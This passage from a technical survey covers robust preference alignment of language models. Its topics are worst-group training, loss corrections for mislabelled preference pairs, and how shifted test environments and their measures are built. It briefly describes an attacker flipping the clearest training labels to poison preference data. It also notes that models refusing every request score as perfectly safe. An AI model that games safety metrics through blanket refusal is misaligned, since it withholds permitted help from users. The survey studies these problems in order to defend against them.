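| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
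| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped when the minority was very small, but on the mathematics task separate models did better once the minority reached 15 percent. The researchers built both tasks around a trait that the groups had in common, which favours the shared layer. Their theoretical guarantee is also too strong. It implies that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even for a group with a single preference pair, which cannot show how that group weighs the shared features.

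Small groups are also a problem for group-robust preference optimization. Its convergence bound implies that the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N/N_{\min}$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Reducing the smaller of two groups from half the data to 1 percent therefore multiplies the required steps by 50. Collecting equal amounts of data from each group would remove this imbalance, but the model may still serve some groups worse than others. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave demographic groups matched training budgets, and the gaps between the best- and worst-served groups still widened.

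Many datasets do not record who made each choice. Ramesh and colleagues' method needs group labels both in training and in use, because its policy's prompt includes the group. MaxMin-RLHF can infer groups, but only if each annotator makes several choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that no method can recover even the average reward from one anonymous choice per person.

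Suppose 70 percent of users rate answer A one point above answer B, and the other 30 percent rate B five points above A. B has the higher average reward, by 0.8 points, but A wins 51 percent of the comparisons. A would also win 51 percent if every user very slightly preferred it. Developers who want to protect groups therefore have to plan for this when they collect the data, by recording which annotator made each choice and showing annotators answers that people disagree about.

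### When the worst-served group is only the hardest

A group's loss can be high because the policy fits it poorly or because its members disagree. In the last row of the programmers' table, the policy fits both groups as well as possible, yet the experienced programmers still have a loss of 0.50 because their choices are less consistent. The weight update would keep shifting weight to them even though the policy can't reduce their loss any further. Worst-group training minimizes only the highest group loss, so the beginners' loss could rise to 0.50 without affecting the objective. The policy could predict that beginners choose bare code 36 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent, and still count as optimal.

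Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's benefit with the best achievable for that group. Their measure, distortion, is the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed distribution over answers, divided by the benefit it gets from the policy. A distortion of 1.25 means the group could have had 25 percent more benefit. Their algorithm keeps one distribution over answers for each group and updates it after every comparison by a member. A user who belongs to several groups, such as a young person with expert knowledge, receives a weighted mixture of those groups' distributions.

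They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one distribution for everybody. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under the single learned distribution.

This answers the objection about hard groups, but so far only for one prompt with a fixed list of answers, and only when group memberships are known in both training and use. Small groups still require many participants. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members who take part, so reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1 percent of users takes about 100 times as many participants as reaching it for the whole population.

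### Worst-group training as an ethical choice

Experiments can't settle whether the worst-off group should determine how a policy is trained. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a paper on cooperating agents, describes a family of objectives that runs from the sum of everyone's rewards, through the sum of their logarithms, to the lowest reward alone. Suppose one policy gives two equally large groups rewards of 9 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first policy has the higher sum, but the second scores higher on the other two objectives. Maximizing the lowest reward would also mean choosing 4.1 for both groups over 9 and 4, although one group would lose 4.9 points and the other would gain only 0.1.

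Developers can also balance average loss against worst-group loss. Ramesh and colleagues propose minimizing $(1-\chi)$ times the average loss plus $\chi$ times the worst-group loss. For the programmers whose group is unknown, $\chi=0.1$ lowers the beginners' loss from 1.01 to 0.88 and raises the average in the original mix only from 0.641 to 0.648. A small $\chi$ can therefore help the worst-off group considerably, but the right value depends on how far the mix of users may change and how much the developer thinks each group is owed.

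### Rare preferences without retraining

Some unusual preferences belong to individuals rather than to any recorded group. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, accommodate such preferences by changing how a trained model is queried. They represent a preference as a direction $v=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, whose components are the weights on helpfulness and verbosity. A reward model scores each answer on both qualities, and the user's rating is the weighted sum of the two scores.

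A model may write poor answers when the prompt specifies a combination of preference weights that was rare in training. The method therefore prompts the model with five nearby combinations, each at most 30 degrees away, and generates one answer for each. It then scores all five answers by the user's original weights and returns the best. Suppose the user weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, which is 45 degrees. An answer written for 45 degrees scores 2 on both, for a weighted total of 2.8. An answer written for 20 degrees scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on verbosity, for a weighted total of 3.5, so the user receives the second answer.

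The comparison method also generates five answers and selects the best by the same score, but it generates all five at the user's exact setting. Any advantage must therefore come from the neighbouring settings and not from extra attempts. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the neighbourhood method's answer. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models, one was trained to follow preference directions, one had ordinary DPO, and one had only instruction tuning.

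| Model and prompts | 10° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional training, UltraFeedback | 55.1% | 59.3% | 69.1% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 51.5% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Instruction tuning, UltraFeedback | 51.8% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| Instruction tuning, HelpSteer2 | 52.1% | 66.7% | 94.3% |

Mao and colleagues summarize their results as win rates of up to 69 percent, which matches the result for the directionally trained model but excludes the higher 94.3 percent. They also give two different averages for the last row's model and prompts, 65.4 and 67.3 percent, so that row may be unreliable. The gain for the DPO model is close to zero. Human raters and a second language-model judge also favored the method overall.

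The theoretical argument is mostly circular, because it assumes that neighbouring settings produce better answers even by the user's own standard. This is plausible for neighbours closer to the training data, but some neighbours may be farther from it. The researchers showed that scores barely change when the direction turns by 5 or 10 degrees, but the method allows turns of up to 30 degrees.

The method needs no group labels or retraining, but users must be able to express what they want as a setting, and the system must generate five answers for every reply. The method also relies on the reward model being accurate for rare preferences, which are likely to be the ones with the least training data.

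## Correcting for mislabelled preference pairs

Methods that protect rare preferences assume that the recorded choices are genuine, but some are mistakes. *RE-PO* lists several causes, including annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and deliberately bad labels.

### How wrong labels resemble a distribution shift

Researchers usually test corrections for wrong labels by flipping some of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. Jian and Yang count this as a distribution shift, and formally it looks like one, because the same two answers can get different labels in training and testing.

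A developer who knows how the labelling errors arose may be able to recover the correct labels from the training data alone. After a real change in preferences, however, the developer cannot learn what the new users want from the old data.

Even the error rate is hard to know. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found noise levels of 20 to 40 percent in preference data, whether people or language models did the labelling. But these figures include ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, a third of the labels favoured the lower-reward answer even though there were no misclicks.

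### Corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. Write $L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. The loss for the reversed label is $L(-m)$, which equals $L(m)+m$. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m) = L(m)+\varepsilon m .$$

This is label smoothing, a standard technique for classifiers, applied to preferences. The loss stops falling when $\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon$, which gives a finite best margin of

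$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At the best margin, the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which is the chance that the label is right. This margin is about 2.9 for a flip rate of 5 percent and 1.4 for 20 percent.

When $\rho_S=\varepsilon$, TPO's loss with the preference penalty, $L(m)+\rho_S\max(m,0)$, equals the cDPO loss for positive margins, so both have the same best margin. The two losses differ only on pairs that the policy ranks against the label, where $m$ is negative. On those pairs, cDPO's $\varepsilon m$ term makes the push towards the recorded label weaker than in DPO, while TPO's penalty is zero, so it pushes as strongly as DPO.

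Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed-label loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, minimizes

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m .$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. Let $m$ now be the margin in favour of the answer that is truly preferred. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is correct and the loss is as above. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed, and $L(m)$ and $L(-m)$ swap places. The average is

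$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]L(m)+\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(m),$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. The rDPO loss on noisy labels is therefore an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on clean ones.

The table shows the calculation for one pair, using a flip rate of 20 percent and policy A from the earlier DPO example, whose margin is 0.5.

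| Loss | Label correct | Label reversed | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.574 |
| cDPO | 0.574 | 0.874 | 0.634 |
| rDPO | 0.307 | 1.141 | 0.474 |

Only rDPO's average matches the clean loss of 0.474. cDPO narrows the gap between the two labels, and rDPO widens it.

The same contrast appears in the training steps. DPO widens a pair's margin with a gradient weight of $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.38 for this pair. cDPO lowers the weight by $\varepsilon$, to 0.18, and rDPO raises it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to 0.71. rDPO therefore moves the policy further in the wrong direction than DPO when the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the policy still moves faster in the right direction on average.

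Because rDPO relies on averaging, it needs more data than DPO does with clean labels. For policies with fixed features and adjustable weights, it provably needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

The rDPO loss on a single pair falls without limit as the margin grows. If each pair has only one label, a large model that can fit every pair separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the margins of mislabelled pairs. The unbiasedness proof does not rule this out, because it covers the average loss of a fixed policy, not a policy fitted to particular flipped labels.

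A developer could also minimize $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)\big]$, the exact negative log-likelihood of a noisy label. The cDPO loss is an upper bound on this loss. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the likelihood gives a biased estimate of the DPO loss, but with enough labels it still leads to the correct preference probabilities. Its loss on any one pair also stays between $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and $-\log\varepsilon$.

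IPO limits the margin without a flip rate. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it, the loss is

$$\Big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target difference is 5, which policy A meets exactly. Its DPO margin of 0.5 is what cDPO would aim for at a flip rate of 38 percent, so IPO is very cautious about each label. The fixed target has a cost. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability 8 lower than the other answer's, a gain of 5 still leaves it 3 behind. And because the loss is squared, IPO pushes hardest on the pairs farthest from the target, which may be the mislabelled ones.

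### Two opposite responses to a high loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also avoid estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr.DPO, adds one line of code to DPO and minimizes

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-L/\beta'}\big].$$

Each pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-L/\beta'}$, so pairs with a higher loss get less weight. KLDPO gives them more weight because it uses the exponential weights derived earlier for worst-case training, which are proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$. The table compares the two weightings on three pairs, with both temperatures set to 1.

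| Loss on the pair | DPO weight | Dr.DPO weight | KLDPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 51% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 46% | 5% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 3% | 90% |

These weights multiply the force that DPO already applies to each pair, which is larger for pairs with a high loss. After this multiplication, the third pair supplies 77 percent of the total force under DPO, 17 percent under Dr.DPO and 98 percent under KLDPO.

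Dr.DPO's formula selects the best case, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as training against the worst case. It picks the nearby distribution with the highest average log-likelihood, which is the one where the policy already has the lowest loss, because log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed. In their example with $\beta'=0.1$, nearly all the weight likewise goes to a clean pair rather than a flipped one. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, so it cannot guarantee a low loss.

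The method can still be sound because it has a different aim from worst-case training. If some labels are wrong, the clean distribution is near the noisy one, and the policy's low losses are a clue to where it lies.

At the default setting of $\beta'=1$ there is a simple reason why Dr.DPO can do without a flip rate. Since $e^{-L(m)}=\sigma(m)$, it maximizes the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded choices. Let that average be $a$ on clean labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, the expected average becomes

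$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a .$$

For any flip rate below one half, this is largest when $a$ is largest, so in expectation the flips do not change which policy is best.

Dr.DPO's drawback is that it no longer learns how strongly people prefer an answer. In the earlier comparison, 90 percent of annotators prefer answer A, but one click in five is wrong, so only 74 percent of the labels favour A. With many labels for this comparison, each loss leads the policy to a different probability.

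| Loss | Probability that the policy gives to A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 64% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 90% |
| Dr.DPO, $\beta'=1$ | approaches 100% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 63% |

All five methods rank A first, but only rDPO recovers the true share. If the 74 percent had reflected real disagreement and no labelling mistakes, DPO would be right, and rDPO would inflate the share who prefer A from 74 to 90 percent.

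In the earlier example, 66 percent of the programmers' pooled choices favour bare code. Dr.DPO would push the probability of choosing bare code towards 100 percent, treating most of the beginners' choices as if they were errors. KLDPO would instead lower the probability to 58 percent, closer to the even split that worst-group training leads to.

A pair may have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it records a rare case that the policy has not learned. All pairs start with the same loss, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. A pair's loss then rises if training on the other pairs pushes the policy towards the opposite preference, whether the label came from a mistaken click or a beginner's honest choice. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, 1 percent record a rare preference, and both kinds end up with high losses, five in six high-loss pairs are errors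 and Dr.DPO is the better choice. If the proportions are reversed, KLDPO is better. The losses alone do not show the proportions, but a second round of annotation on the high-loss pairs would, because independent annotators from the same group will tend to repeat an honest choice and correct a mistaken one.

### Experiments with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction, rDPO, on generating positive film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four reviews for each opening, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, which left 10,000 training pairs, and then flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

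Smoothing therefore did slightly worse than no correction, but only when the policy learned directly from the pairs. When the researchers used the noisy labels to train a reward model and then ran PPO, the scores were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. The task suits rDPO because every flip is random and the true ranking depends on a single quality that the policy can learn from many pairs.

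The researchers also used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue without adding flipped labels. rDPO worked best with an assumed flip rate of 10 percent, the lowest of four rates tested, which went up to 40 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate by 51 percent over the starting policy, compared with 46 percent for DPO and 39 percent for cDPO.

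Wu and colleagues flipped labels in the same dialogue dataset and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of test pairs that the policy ranked correctly. The last two rows show how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answer better than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Measure and flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
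| Accuracy, 0% | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Accuracy, 20% | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Accuracy, 30% | 58.5 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| Accuracy, 40% | 55.2 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Win rate, 0% | 54.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Win rate, 40% | 49.0 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 61.7 |

Dr.DPO has the highest accuracy in every row, but most of its lead was already there with no labels flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40 percent, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for Dr.DPO, 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead at 0 percent to mistakes already in the dataset. That is plausible, but accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher, so a loss that pushes every comparison towards the majority's choice would also score higher.

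The win rates are less convincing evidence of robustness. Dr.DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40 percent of its labels were reversed, and no account of label noise predicts that wrong labels improve answers. At that noise level, Dr.DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 8.0 and DPO's was 8.3, so Dr.DPO did not gain its advantage over DPO by moving further from the reference policy.

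IPO did worse than DPO in the study on film reviews. But in the study on dialogue data, with 30 percent of the preference labels flipped, IPO ranked 61.5 percent of the pairs correctly, 3 percentage points more than DPO.

### Flips aimed at the clearest pairs

Random flips are the easiest case for these corrections. Jian and Yang also tested an attacker who reverses the pairs with the largest gap in reward, where the correct answer is most obvious. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on their emotion task with 10 to 40 percent of the training labels flipped, either at random or as the attacker would, and tested it on clean labels. They describe the results in words and a graph.

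All the methods got worse as the flip rate rose. With random flips, rDPO did best, and TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr.DPO. With targeted flips, Dr.DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO did best at higher ones.

The result for the targeted attack fits how the losses work. When only a few pairs are reversed, they conflict with what the policy learns from the rest, so their losses are high and Dr.DPO gives them little weight. When the attacker reverses 40 percent of the pairs, starting with the clearest, the strongest evidence in the dataset favours the wrong responses. The policy may then learn the reversed preference, and Dr.DPO would give little weight to the correctly labelled pairs instead. TPO caps the margin, which limits how much any pair can change the policy, whether or not its label is correct. rDPO assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled,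 which is not true under this attack.

In their comparison, Jian and Yang capped rDPO's assumed flip rate at 20 percent, even when the true rate was 40 percent, so it may have undercorrected. They also switched off TPO's protection against changes in groups and prompts, which left only the preference term. That term equals the cDPO loss wherever the margin is positive, but they did not test cDPO itself. Their experiment is therefore mostly a test of label smoothing, and a more favourable one than the film-review experiment.

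Dr.DPO's discounting also lowered accuracy in this task when the labels were clean. With no flips and no shift, Dr.DPO ranked 84.2 percent of the test pairs correctly with the Llama model, compared with 88.8 percent for DPO. A reward model had supplied every label in that dataset, so a high loss could not come from a careless annotator.

### When a method has a second source of labels

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40 percent of the labels in a safety dataset, trained policies on the result and tested them on clean pairs. Their method, ShaPO, trains a policy to keep its loss low under small changes to the weights most closely tied to safety. A version built on DPO-type losses kept a higher win rate than DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO at every flip rate, according to their description of a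 graph.

A second version, which takes its training targets from a reward model, did even better. This public 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same family of safety data, before any labels were flipped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage under heavy noise comes from this independent signal.

Their formula makes the point even more strongly. Let $t$ be the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and $p$ the policy's. The loss is

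$$-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p).$$

Reversing the label swaps the two answers, which turns $t$ into $1-t$ and $p$ into $1-p$ and leaves the loss unchanged. As written, this version of ShaPO therefore never uses the labels that the experiment corrupts, whereas the methods it beat learned only from those labels. A fair test would give every method the same reward model, for instance by using it to relabel the pairs before training with DPO.

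None of these flip experiments included KLDPO, so its expected weakness on mislabelled pairs remains a prediction. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' tests on data of mixed quality, where worst-case weighting alone sometimes made results worse.

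## How shifted test environments are built

The label-flipping experiments corrupt the training data and keep the test data clean. In most tests of distribution shift, researchers instead train a model on one distribution, then change the prompts, the preferences, the mix of groups or the whole subject in the test. They also need a source of correct answers for the changed test, and the source they choose largely determines which failures they can detect.

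| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated preferences | Weights on two reward functions | Prompts and reward functions | The reward functions |
| Edited prompts | Wording, language or format | The task | The original label or answer key |
| Regrouped data | Proportions of the groups | Preferences within each group | The original labelling rule |
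| Transfer between domains | Subject, style and often annotators | The broad task | A judge, or labels from the new domain |
| Safety transfer | The harmful requests | The aim of avoiding harm | A safety classifier |
| Gold-reward simulation | The policy's own answers | Prompts and preferences | The gold reward model |

### Simulated preferences

Xu and colleagues, who proposed KLDPO and WDPO, built a test from the Emotion dataset, a collection of texts with emotion labels. They trained a small classifier to score any text from 0 to 1 on each of five emotions, and used two of these scores as reward functions. A simulated annotator with mixing weight $\alpha$ gives a text the reward

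$$R_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}.$$

In training, $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the annotator mostly rewarded fear. The policy wrote two continuations of each prompt, and the researchers sampled the preference label from the Bradley-Terry model. For the test, they moved $\alpha$ towards 1 and measured the average reward of the policy's new texts.

Suppose one text scores 0.9 for fear and 0.2 for anger, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $\alpha=0.1$ their rewards are 0.83 and 0.54, so the first text is better. With $\alpha=0.8$ the rewards are 0.34 and 0.82, so the second is better. The order switches at about $\alpha=0.36$. But a text that scores higher on both emotions has the higher reward at every $\alpha$, so even a large change in the weights leaves some labels unchanged.

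The classifier's scores also limit how strong the simulated preferences can be. Two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so unless the researchers rescaled them, the better text wins a comparison at most 73 percent of the time. On average, at least 27 percent of the training labels would then favour the worse text, so the test would measure resistance to random labels as well as to changed preferences.

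Jian and Yang used the same dataset and the same two emotions to test TPO, but changed almost everything else. They sampled eight continuations of each prompt from their policy, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and dropped pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.02. They trained with $\alpha=0.2$, tested with $\alpha=0.8$, and measured how often the policy ranked a given pair correctly. Sahu and Wells stayed closer to the original design and measured the average reward of new texts on 64 held-out prompts. Results from "the Emotion test" are therefore comparable across papers only if the papers use the same measure.

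The move from 0.2 to 0.8 was milder than the near-reversal of preferences it sounds like. A 500-million-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO ranked 86.9 percent of pairs correctly before the shift and 82.9 percent after it. If the test used the same pairs both times, the model must have been wrong about every reversed label either before or after the shift. Its error rates of 13.1 and 17.1 percent add up to 30.2 percent, so at most about 30 percent of the labels can have changed.

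Xu and colleagues' second test uses ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities. They trained policies on preferences for an equal mixture of two qualities, then scored the policies on five measures, including ArmoRM's overall score. ArmoRM both labels the training pairs and grades the results, so the test cannot reveal a mistake that it makes consistently. The qualities tested may also overlap with those used in training. For example, a policy trained for truthfulness probably becomes more correct too.

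Gold-reward simulations, such as those of Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues, keep the preferences fixed, so only the policy's answers change. This design isolates answer shift better than any of the others, and researchers can use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved. These simulations provide no evidence about users whose preferences differ from the gold model's.

### Edited prompts

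Researchers can also change the prompt in a way that should not affect the answer. Jin and colleagues tested DRTO on three versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems: the original, one with an added instruction to reason step by step, and a Spanish translation. The numerical answers are the same in all three, so the original answer key still applies.

Changing a prompt does not always make it harder. The method that DRTO extends solved 73.2 percent of the original problems and 74.4 percent with an added instruction, but only 66.0 percent when the problems were translated into Spanish.

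For TPO's prompt test, Jian and Yang replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, and only if the word was feel, happy, sad, angry, afraid or love. Each prompt was the first four tokens of a text, so many prompts may have contained none of these words and stayed unchanged. DPO's accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was slightly higher on the edited prompts than on the originals, so the test can hardly distinguish a robust method from a fragile one.

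Editing a test example is more likely to invalidate a preference label than a numerical answer. For example, if people preferred a reply because it was witty, they might not prefer its translation. Labels can also become invalid when researchers rewrite the answers instead of the prompts, as in reWordBench and the work of Razin and colleagues.

*RMGAP* (2026) reverses the design by editing prompts so that the right answer changes. Each item in this reward-model benchmark has four answers in different styles, and each answer has three prompts with the same meaning, worded to call for its style. A reward model that always scores the answer in one style highest can be right for only one of the four groups of prompts, however good that answer is.

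### Regrouped data

The Emotion dataset has no user groups, so Jian and Yang created six by using the k-means algorithm to cluster texts with similar embeddings. The clusters made up 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3 percent of the training data, but each made up a sixth of the data in the group test.

These groups contain different kinds of text, but the same reward formula labels them all. The test therefore represents a change in what people write about, but not the conflict between experienced programmers and beginners, who want different answers to the same prompt.

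Changing only the proportions of the clusters also adds little information, because researchers can calculate a model's overall accuracy for any mix from its accuracy on each cluster. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of pairs from the two largest clusters and 75 percent from the other four. Its overall accuracy is 84.8 percent with the training proportions and 80 percent with equal ones, although it has not become worse on any cluster.

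### Transfer between domains and datasets

A more realistic test moves the model to a different collection of real text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) built three such tests in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. In the first, the model learns from preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarises news articles. In the second, it learns from answers on a Reddit forum for engineering questions and then answers cooking questions. In the third, the type of harmful request changes from cybercrime to violence.

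The engineering and cooking forums share a format, so this shift is smaller than the one from Reddit posts to news. In both tests, the language model GPT-5-nano compares the policy's answer with a human-written one from the dataset. Karouzos and colleagues checked the model's judgments against people's on 60 questions from each forum. They matched 62 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as people's judgments matched one another (69 to 77 percent).

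Karouzos and colleagues trained some of their policies on text from the new domain, without preference labels, before the test. This simulates a developer who already knows where the model will be used. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, allow no such preparation. They train a reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets and test it on the other two, and do the same with three harmlessness datasets. Each dataset serves as the training set in turn. Otherwise, a dataset's difficulty could be mistaken for the effect of a shift. Karouzos and colleagues tested each transfer in only one direction.

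The datasets that Le and colleagues use differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling instructions. These differences resemble those a deployed model faces, but they make failures hard to interpret. A reward model that does poorly on the new dataset may have learned a superficial cue, or it may have correctly learned the standards of its original annotators and been tested on labels from annotators with different standards.

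### Safety tests and refusals

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang and colleagues trained policies on one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested them on harmful requests from four others. They report how often two automatic classifiers graded the answers as unsafe.

The two classifiers give very different results. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no safety training answered requests from the HarmBench test, one classifier flagged 87.5 percent of the answers as unsafe and the other flagged 23.5 percent. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the figures were 93.5 and 81.5 percent. Fine-tuning therefore raised the unsafe rate by 6 points according to the first classifier and by 58 points according to the second.

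A model that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of zero. This is a larger problem than classifier error, and a perfect classifier would not fix it. Karouzos and colleagues describe the near-perfect safety scores in their experiments as refusal rates. Yang and colleagues argue that their method does not make models too cautious, since its win rate also rises. But they treat a higher win rate as a sign of greater safety, so a refusal can win a comparison by being the safer response.

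Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, are a better check. XSTest, one of the sources for *RMGAP*, contains many such prompts. If a model's unsafe rate falls while it still answers them, it has learned to distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound harmful.

### What the measures can miss

Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a model scores the preferred answer higher, with ties counting as half. It is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it only measures how a model ranks answers it didn't write. In Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, the implicit reward model ranked answers almost perfectly but never wrote a correct one.

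Their proof shows how this can happen. They multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every wrong one, so accuracy is 100 percent. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$. If the reference policy solved the puzzle once in a billion attempts, the new one would solve it less than three times in a billion.

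Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It reveals failures that an average hides, but it is biased downwards when groups are small, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually below its true value by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 85 percent in each of six groups, and the test has 100 pairs per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 80.5 percent.

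The TPO experiments show a related instability, with DPO's worst-group accuracy on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model falling from 86.2 to 83.4 percent when the groups' proportions became equal. Changing the proportions should not affect accuracy within any group, so the difference probably comes from which pairs happened to be in each test.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. It tests generated text, but it depends on how good the reference is and what the judge detects. Karouzos and colleagues found that policies trained on engineering answers treated cooking questions as engineering problems. When asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, one policy answered with a long explanation of how they stop fat from smoking and catching fire. The standard judge accepted such answers. When the researchers told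 the judge to penalise the wrong kind of expertise, the win rate of a policy trained only on engineering data fell from 61.5 to 57.6 percent.

Judges also see one answer at a time, so they cannot notice repetition across answers. Some policies in the news test were trained on a larger model's summaries. About 10 percent of their summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 percent of the human-written ones. These policies had some of the highest win rates in the study.

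The generalization gap is a model's score on the source domain, where it trained, minus its score on a target domain it did not train on. A small gap can mean that the model is robust or that it is equally bad on both domains. Four models from Karouzos and colleagues' summarization test illustrate this ambiguity.

| Model | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, pretrained only | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
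| OLMo, after DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 |
| Llama, pretrained only | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Llama, after PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO added 46.0 points to OLMo's score for summarising Reddit posts and 27.8 to its score for news, so about 60 percent of the improvement carried over. These gains over the starting model give a clearer picture than the gap between the two scores, which became eight times as large even though the model got far better at summarising news.

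The Llama model had a gap of 29 points before any preference training, so a gap can also reflect the difficulty of the two tasks and the quality of their reference summaries. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at the source task. Before PPO, fine-tuning had given the last model in the table a win rate of 59.6 percent on Reddit posts. PPO lowered that rate by 15 points while improving the model's news summaries.

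Le and colleagues train a large reward model on labels from a smaller one. They propose a net transfer score, which is the large model's gain over the small one on the target dataset, minus any loss on the source dataset. One method would look successful from its 9.95-point gain on the target alone, but it lost 15.67 points on the source, for a net score of −5.72.

Ratios can be misleading when the denominator is small. A common measure in this field divides the large model's gain by the gain it would have made with true labels. One method in the same study scored 1,537.5 percent on this measure on its own training distribution. A gain of 1.23 points would produce that figure if true labels had added only 0.08.

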